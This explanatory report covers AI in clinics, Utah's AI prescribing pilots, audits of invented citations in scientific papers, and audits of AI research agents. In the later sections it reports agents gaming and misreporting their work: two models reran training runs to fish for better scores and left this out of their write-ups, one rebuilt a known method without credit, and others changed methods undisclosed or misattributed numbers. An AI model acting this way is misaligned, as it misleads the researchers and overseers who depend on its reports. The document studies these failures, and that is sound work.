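Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o, and the others worked as usual. AI Consult read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red light. Only a red light, which signalled a possible serious mistake, interrupted the clinician.

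Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. These reductions are relative, so if clinicians without the tool had made diagnostic errors in 10 of every 100 visits, those with it would have made them in about 8.4 of every 100.

Penda had to do more than switch on the software to get this result. In the early weeks, clinicians left a red light unresolved in more than a third of visits, about the same share as the tool would have flagged in the other group. After managers coached the staff and tracked their use of the tool, the share fell to about a fifth.

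The study has weaknesses. The reviewers judged care from the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, but a benefit would be hard to detect because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. OpenAI also helped evaluate its own product. Still, this is the largest of these studies and the only one with real patients, and it found a benefit from a model that many would now consider weak.

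### Why a tool's accuracy does not predict the result

These results look contradictory only if one expects a person with a tool to perform as well as the tool. A simple calculation shows what else matters. Suppose that a doctor alone is right in 75% of cases and a tool in 90%, and that their errors are independent. In 22.5% of cases the doctor is wrong and the tool is right, so it could correct the doctor. In 7.5% the doctor is right and the tool is wrong, so it could mislead. Let $g$ be the share of the useful corrections that the doctor accepts, and $h$ the share of the misleading suggestions. The doctor's accuracy then changes by

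$$0.225\,g - 0.075\,h$$

With a tool that is right nine times out of ten, a doctor who accepts 40% of its useful corrections and 40% of its misleading ones gains 6 percentage points in accuracy. A doctor who accepts 10% of the useful corrections and 50% of the misleading ones loses 1.5 points.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the physicians seem to have had a low $g$. Qazi and colleagues deliberately increased the number of misleading suggestions and found that $h$ was well above zero even among trained physicians. Penda's design addresses both $g$ and $h$. The clinician forms a judgement before the tool comments, so a wrong suggestion is less likely to replace it, and the coaching made clinicians more likely to act on a warning. The 90% figure does not apply to the public, because researchers measured it on complete case descriptions and a chatbot's accuracy depends on what the patient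 types.

This also means that improving a model can help less than one would expect. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% adds little if doctors ignore the tool, and may increase $h$ if they begin to trust it without checking. None of the trials followed people long enough to see whether that happens.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In some cases, no clinician sees the decision before it takes effect. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward, on a daily basis. After that, physicians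 review only a weekly sample.

The system is far more constrained than a chatbot. It treats only adults, excludes severe acne, offers no oral drugs, and can select only from treatment plans the company has approved in advance. It therefore can't invent a drug or a dose, though it can still choose the wrong plan or mistake another skin condition for acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. At that rate, one would expect up to four disagreements among the first 100 patients, although a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the system was wrong.

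How much can such a review detect? If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if this chance is below 5%, so after a clean run the highest rate still in play is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives about 3% for 100 patients without an error, and 0.6% for 500. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the 500. That may be an acceptable risk for a mild cream, but it would not be for a drug with dangerous interactions.

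The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician notices every error, which the trials of automation bias give reason to doubt. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, a clean record over 100 patients is compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. Another assumption is that patients in the early stages resemble later ones, which is uncertain for people who volunteer to try a new app.

An older pilot in Utah covers more drugs and uses larger samples. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has had permission to automate prescription renewals for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says the threshold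 of 250 applies to each class of drug separately, and that reviewers later sample about 10% of renewals. Counting by class is sensible, because a low error rate for blood pressure pills is weak evidence of a low rate for antidepressants. With a 10% sample, though, there is a 35% chance that ten bad renewals would all escape review.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended that the state suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months after the launch, practitioners were still authorizing every renewal and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic also gave the office analyses of cases in which its system and the clinicians disagreed. The analyses used a published framework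 for rating medical risk, and none of the reported cases was rated above minor to moderate. Because clinicians authorized every renewal, the absence of reported serious incidents is evidence about the system and the clinicians together, and not yet about the system alone.

The Utah Office of AI Policy set pass marks for Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medication. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first test about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% would fail it about 11% of the time. The larger second sample makes a weak system much less likely to pass by chance, but physicians review those decisions after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy.

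## Audits of invented citations in scientific papers

Researchers in the medical trials planted errors and counted how many the physicians missed. Auditors can measure a similar failure in published scientific papers, because anyone can look up a paper's references in a literature database.

Invented citations often contain real parts. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in Nature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned early in 2026 that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named the wrong journal, and its DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) did not lead to his work. A co-author of the dental paper said a language model had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March.

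### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the references of 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from four collections. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds published biomedical papers.

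The team's software extracted the title from each reference and looked for a similar one in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced that to 1.54%. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

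Many of the references still unmatched after this are real. Some come from journals that the databases don't cover, and others have titles that the software garbled. Such failures were just as common before ChatGPT, and the unmatched rate stayed roughly level until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over that earlier rate. If 0.5% of references were unmatched before language models and 0.9% are now, they would estimate that 0.4% are invented, without being able to identify which ones.

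| Collection | Invented, share of all references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented citations across the four collections. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile references automatically.

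Most of the affected papers have reference lists that are nearly all real, which suggests that these totals do not come from a few fraudulent manuscripts full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

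Senior authors on papers with invented citations tend to have published less. Compared with those on similar papers from the same field and time, they had 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing at about the same rate as the others. Invented citations are also more common in papers by single authors and small teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

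The author names in invented citations are often made up too. When a name matches a real researcher, that person has on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors cited in comparable real references. Male names are also 6.4 percentage points more common. The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors, so language models may be shifting credit towards them through many citations that this kind of audit would not flag.

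### What moderators and journals let through

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv. In 30,981 manuscripts they had rejected, the share of invented references had reached about 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, and they don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

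To test whether journals catch invented citations, the team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They report that 85.3% of the invented citations were still there. This figure covers only preprints that were published, so it leaves out any papers that journals rejected because of their references. It may also include real references that the software failed to match, which journals had no reason to remove. The result therefore supports the claim that editing rarely cleans up a reference list more strongly than the claim that journals stop only 15% of invented citations.

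The rate of invented citations is clearly higher in the lowest tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly lower in the highest tenth. Among the journals in between, it varies from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### Experiments that ask models for references

In experiments published between 2023 and 2025, language models asked for references invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of them. The lowest figure comes from Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University, who had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 references, 35 did not exist, and about 45% of the real ones contained errors. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on major depression, but 28% and 29% of those on two less familiar disorders. Mallett (2025) reported in *Study* that 64% of the invented references with a DOI linked to a real paper on another subject.

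A model seems to recall a paper better the more often it has been cited. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references. Only 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Its references to papers with more than about 1,200 citations were nearly word-perfect. This fits the preference for prominent authors that Zhao and colleagues found, and the theory that models invent what their training text rarely repeats.

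The largest such experiment is from March 2026. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and looked them up in three databases. The share that he classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates depend heavily on his scoring rule. Each reference gets a score out of 100 for its best match:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

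Here $T$, $A$ and $Y$ measure agreement on title, authors and year, each from 0 to 1. A citation that scores below 80 counts as hallucinated. A citation to a real paper with the exact title, half the authors and the wrong year would score 70 and so count as hallucinated.

About 58% of the references counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 references in that range, it confirmed 71 as real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%, with rates for the ten models ranging from 9.3% to 23.8%. These lower rates are closer to what most people would understand by an invented citation.

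Other features of the design limit what the rates mean. Models hallucinated more when asked for recent work (74%) than for classic papers (55%). Both figures exceed the overall rate of 42%, probably because the total includes prompts that gave the model a list of real papers to choose from. Naser also reports that no model cited anything unprompted and concludes that asking for references causes the problem. But the prompt in that condition told the models not to cite, so it could not test whether they would cite unprompted.

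He also found, more usefully, that a title was more likely to match a real publication when more than one model gave it. Only 16.5% of titles that a single model gave were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Repetition within one model had a similar effect. References that appeared in at least two of three attempts matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once. The experiments on semantic entropy also found that invented details vary from one attempt to the next.

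Garbled titles explain part of the contrast. If a model slightly miswords a real paper's title, the result will match neither the database nor another model's version. Related models are also less independent, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared over half of their combined titles. Models also agree more often on famous papers, so a researcher who kept only the references that three models agreed on would lose many real but obscure ones. A database search is a better check where one is available.

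### Why the two kinds of figure differ

A rate of 20% in an experiment and one of 0.39% on arXiv can both be right, because they are shares of different things. An experiment counts invented references among those a model wrote, usually from memory and before anyone checked them. An audit counts them among all references in finished papers, most of which may never have involved a model. Roughly,

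$$\text{rate in papers} = f \times h \times m$$

where $f$ is the share of references that authors took from a model, $h$ is the share of those that the model invented, and $m$ is the share of the invented ones that people failed to remove. If $h$ is 20%, arXiv's rate implies that $f \times m$ is about 2%. Authors might take 20% of their references from models and miss one invented reference in ten, or take 4% and miss half. An audit cannot distinguish these cases.

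The value of $h$ has also changed. Naser excluded the largest models of the time, and his models could not search. An assistant that looks papers up will produce fewer invented references, but the rates in published papers kept rising through August 2025, perhaps because more authors were using models or checking their references less.

### How far to trust the large audit

An excess of unmatched references is evidence of invented citations only if nothing else changed the unmatched rate. A change of 0.1 percentage points from another cause would equal a quarter of the estimate for arXiv and nearly half of the estimate for bioRxiv. Parsing errors cancel out if their rate is constant, but formats change, and the team had to extract references from PDFs for 39% of arXiv papers. An influx of new authors could also raise the unmatched rate, even if none of them used AI, if newcomers have always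 cited more work that databases don't cover.

Zhao and colleagues report that their estimates held up in sensitivity tests. The rise appears in all four collections, and its timing is hard to explain by other causes. Papers whose wording suggests AI assistance also have more invented citations. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and invented citations is 0.44, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

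The six-digit total for 2025 is uncertain because it relies on extrapolation. The data end in August, and the team assumed that the trend continued. If each of the last four months only matched August, together they would contribute about 51,000 citations, over a third of the total. Nearly two thirds of August's count was itself scaled up from a 10% sample of PubMed Central papers.

Other choices push the estimate down. The method does not count citations with invented authors or journals if the title is real. It also treats a nonexistent title as real once enough papers have cited it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries on Google Scholar. On balance, "well over 100,000 in 2025" seems a fair reading.

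### Audits that judge each reference

Other auditors look for individual invented references and confirm each one. Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the largest of these audits, covering nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, in The Lancet in May 2026. They found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one of every 458 from 2025, and one of every 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

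The Lancet team identified 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about 4 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at 270 in 100,000 for August 2025, and the difference in dates is far too small to explain the gap. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. This method catches an invented reference that carries another paper's identifier but misses one with no identifier, and one would expect a paper that doesn't exist to have none. The team also did not measure how many invented references their method missed, so their figures are a good guide to the trend but not to the actual rate.

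Naddaf and Quill, working with the company Grounded AI, examined more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025. Software ranked the publications by risk, and Nature's journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 had been flagged by mistake, and 13 remained unclear. If that rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all 7 million publications that year, more than 110,000 would have such a reference. A few hundred lower-ranked publications also carried some risk, so the true share is probably higher.

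Computer science has the most audits. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found about 300 papers with invented citations at language processing conferences, half of them at EMNLP 2025. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, counted references to nonexistent works and references with largely wrong author lists at four conferences. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no untraceable references in the 2021 proceedings of four conferences, but some in all four of the 2025 proceedings. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covered computing education research.

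| Audit | Publications | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.4% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | at least 1.6% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | A computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language processing conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four computing conferences, 2025 | 2% to 6%, including reworded titles |
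| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | about 5% with two or more |

The definitions differ too much to rank the fields, but outside the Lancet audit the shares are all a few per cent.

These audits need manual checking because software raises many false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a database search found no match for 239 references, yet the whole study confirmed only 30 as invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. At that rate, an editor checking 1,000 references, four of them invented, would have about 500 false alarms to clear. However, the sample came from only three documents, and screening at conferences has produced far fewer flags.

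### Real papers cited for the wrong claims

None of these audits counts citations of real papers that don't support the author's claim. That error long predates chatbots and is much more common than invented citations. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) quotes a 2015 review of the medical literature, which estimated that 25.4% of citations misreported their source and 11.9% did so seriously. The rate of serious errors is over 40 times the rate of invented citations in PubMed Central.

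Language models also cite real papers that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on open biomedical questions, had another model judge whether each cited source supported the agent's claim. About 13% of citations to published papers and 20% of citations to trial registries pointed to a real but wrong source. A further 28% were only partly relevant. These rates look similar to the human rate, but they can't show whether models or humans do worse, because the definitions differ and an AI did the judging.

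It is therefore unknown whether language models have made published citations less faithful overall. They could even have made them more faithful, if authors use them to check sources they would otherwise have cited unread. To find out, experts or a well-tested program would have to compare claims with their cited sources in papers from before and after 2022. Zhao and colleagues consider reliably detecting unfaithful citations an unsolved problem.

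### New rules in 2026

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain invented references or other clear signs of unchecked AI output. After the ban, they can post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, told Nature that authors could appeal. He argued that a paper with such errors cannot be trusted, asking "what else are they not checking for?" Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

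arXiv's workload supports that doubt. Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly double the number two years earlier. arXiv began to limit submissions on 1 October. Avasthi (2026) gives the limit as two a month per person and objects that the volunteers' time now determines how much science gets posted. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found that arXiv still received about 42,000 papers in October. The daily rate barely changed, since October is a day longer than September.

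Conferences have gone further, because they can check every paper before a deadline. ICLR, a machine learning conference, treats invented references as an ethics violation and rejects the paper without review. For its 2026 meeting, the company GPTZero screened over 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The chairs rejected the manuscripts confirmed to contain invented references but did not say how many there were. ACL, the main conference on language processing, rejected over 100 already accepted papers after software flagged their references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. GPTZero, which supplies the software for EMNLP 2026, says the conference planned to screen every reference and may bar authors for two years.

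Journals vary more in how they handle invented references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

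### Whether the checks work

The ACL case is the most direct evidence that checking helps. Over 100 papers had passed peer review with invented citations, and a systematic check stopped them before publication. Checking can also be cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of running their software on one conference at about four cents per paper, excluding the time people spend on false alarms.

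Grounded AI reports that its tool flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. This suggests that publishers already remove a large share of them, which qualifies the 85.3% survival rate among preprints. But journals also reject many weak papers for other reasons, and the submissions came from pilot programmes, so screening may explain only part of the difference.

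The rate of invented citations in published papers had not started to fall by early 2026, when the Lancet audit ended. Most of the papers in that audit were reviewed before the new rules, so it cannot show whether the rules work. Repeating the audit on papers submitted after mid-2026 could help test their effect. Even a sharp fall would not necessarily mean that authors had read the papers they cite, because an author can run the same software before submission and delete the citations it flags without reading the rest.

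## How reliable AI systems are when they do the research

A database search can show whether a cited paper exists, but it can't confirm a new research result. How much work that takes depends on the field. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof step by step if someone writes it in a formal language. In most empirical research, an expert has to read the paper, inspect the code and judge whether the data support the conclusion. AI systems now produce both kinds of research, and their mistakes matter much more where results are harder to check.

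### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

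The model failed far more often than it succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. Only about 9% of them therefore led to a published result. But the attempts took little computing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

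Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has checked every manuscript. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no such code. This is consistent with the idea that writing a proof in Lean exposes sign errors, but the evidence is weak because all three withdrawals came from a single error.

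Without a computer check, experts have to read each proof. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems set by specialists. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct after feedback from experts. One proof that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong, and specialists were still assessing several others. Reviewing 722 manuscripts this way would take far more expert time.

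### What a Lean check guarantees

Formal verification means checking a proof with a computer program. In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If a step doesn't follow, the code won't compile. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, but still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one.

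The Xena post gives an example of a faulty statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That makes it false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the code as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any proof of it. Accidentally including a condition that no number can satisfy is more dangerous, because the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a short proof that doesn't establish the intended result.

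Anthropic used AI to generate a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. The code runs to 13 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but the theorem takes only a few lines to state. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, tried to compile the code and ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

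AI has also proved new theorems and written the proofs in Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems in areas such as coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computing at list prices, and later wrote each one in Lean.

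Some statements are much harder to check than Fermat's. Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

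The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader could easily assume it did. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though the Xena post gives no reason to expect failures.

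Two technical risks remain when Lean checks a proof. The proof's author can add an unproved assumption as an extra axiom, so anyone reviewing the proof should list the axioms it uses. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, could also contain a bug that lets a false proof through. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of one such bug in August 2026. A Lean check is still useful despite these risks, and both are easier to investigate than a long informal proof.

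These checks are also getting cheaper. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Some Lean experts worry about the rush to formalize mathematics. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

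### Epoch AI's test of invention

Research on training methods also seems easy to check, because a better method should produce a model with a higher score. The research group Epoch AI used such scores to test whether agents can invent a method as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Neither had internet access.

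On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training slower, and at equal training time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15%. That part seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overclaimed. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and reported the better results. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some measures, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described their methods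 at length as if the methods were new and useful.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Checking them sentence by sentence might therefore have turned up no errors, although a reader would have come away with a false impression. The researchers had to examine the training runs to find out how little the methods had achieved.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. A lack of ideas therefore cannot fully explain the poor results. However, this is one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

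### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The team relied on their judgment because a score can't settle whether a piece of research asks a good question or draws a sensible conclusion.

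The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. People did step in to repair a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The authors rejected both of the AI agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent studied the personas that language models adopt. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent was supposed to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. This was overclaiming, even though the claim was negative, and Viet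 Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called it "a huge leap".

Both agents could get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. One of the outside reviewing tools was more lenient, and both agents gave its favourable verdict too much weight. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers were good judges of research or would reject nearly everything, because they had only two papers and both were bad.

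Unlike Epoch, this study found no evidence that agents hid or misrepresented experiments. The agents often dropped attractive claims when the data went against them. The results may differ because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a single score, while these agents were trying to satisfy reviewers. The models and instructions also differed, so this is only a guess.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Both original agents also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

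### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Larger audits check whether an agent's paper matches the work behind it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents each write papers on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge compared each paper with the agent's files, and only 21 of the 135 passed every integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21, while the agents running Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 wrote none.

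*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers and found that the agents had not invented most of the unsupported numbers. About four in five were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For instance, a paper might report an accuracy of 87% for one model when the agent had measured it on another.

A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the text around a number with the labels on the possible sources. When it certified a claim as traceable, people agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only 23% of claims, and most of the others were also traceable.

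The original pass rate is uncertain because it depends on how strict the judge is. When the team had a different AI model judge 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the original judge had, although both ranked the developers' agents in the same order.

Rerunning the code provides another check. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 collections of code and results that research agents had produced. The code reproduced the reported figures in 33 of them, but in eight of those it did something different from what the paper described, so only 25 passed both checks. The audit found no invented datasets and only one case in which an agent had written a result directly into the code. It was more common for agents to change the method without disclosing it, or for test answers to leak into the training data.

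*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent such errors by linking each claim to its evidence as it writes. Its developers, at Google, audited 15 of its papers and 15 from each of four other systems. For the worst of those four, they could reproduce the reported score in only 42% of papers. Across the four, the method described in the paper matched the code in 20% to 80% of cases. ScientistOne's papers passed all 12 score checks, and the method matched the code in 14 of 15. Because the developers also designed the audit, other researchers should repeat the comparison. Still, the result suggests that agents can avoid many of these errors if they have to link each claim to a source.

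### Where the statements go wrong

An integrity audit can show that a number came from the right experiment, but the conclusion drawn from it may still be wrong. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy separately for different kinds of statement made by their own system, also called Kosmos, which analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one by doing their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

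| Kind of statement | Supported | Share of statements of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable when it interpreted its findings. The sample had only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%, but the gap between them and its other statements is probably not just chance. Errors in the underlying findings could explain part of the gap. If a synthesis needed one correct analysis and one correct finding from the literature, and errors were independent, both would be correct about 70% of the time ($0.855 \times 0.821$). The rest of the gap would then come from the interpretation itself.

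In one of the reports, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and closely reproduced the measurements from a human team's unpublished study. It then tried to rule out one explanation, that the animals were making more of certain molecules from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each molecule was present, not how fast the animals were making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion therefore cannot be definitive.

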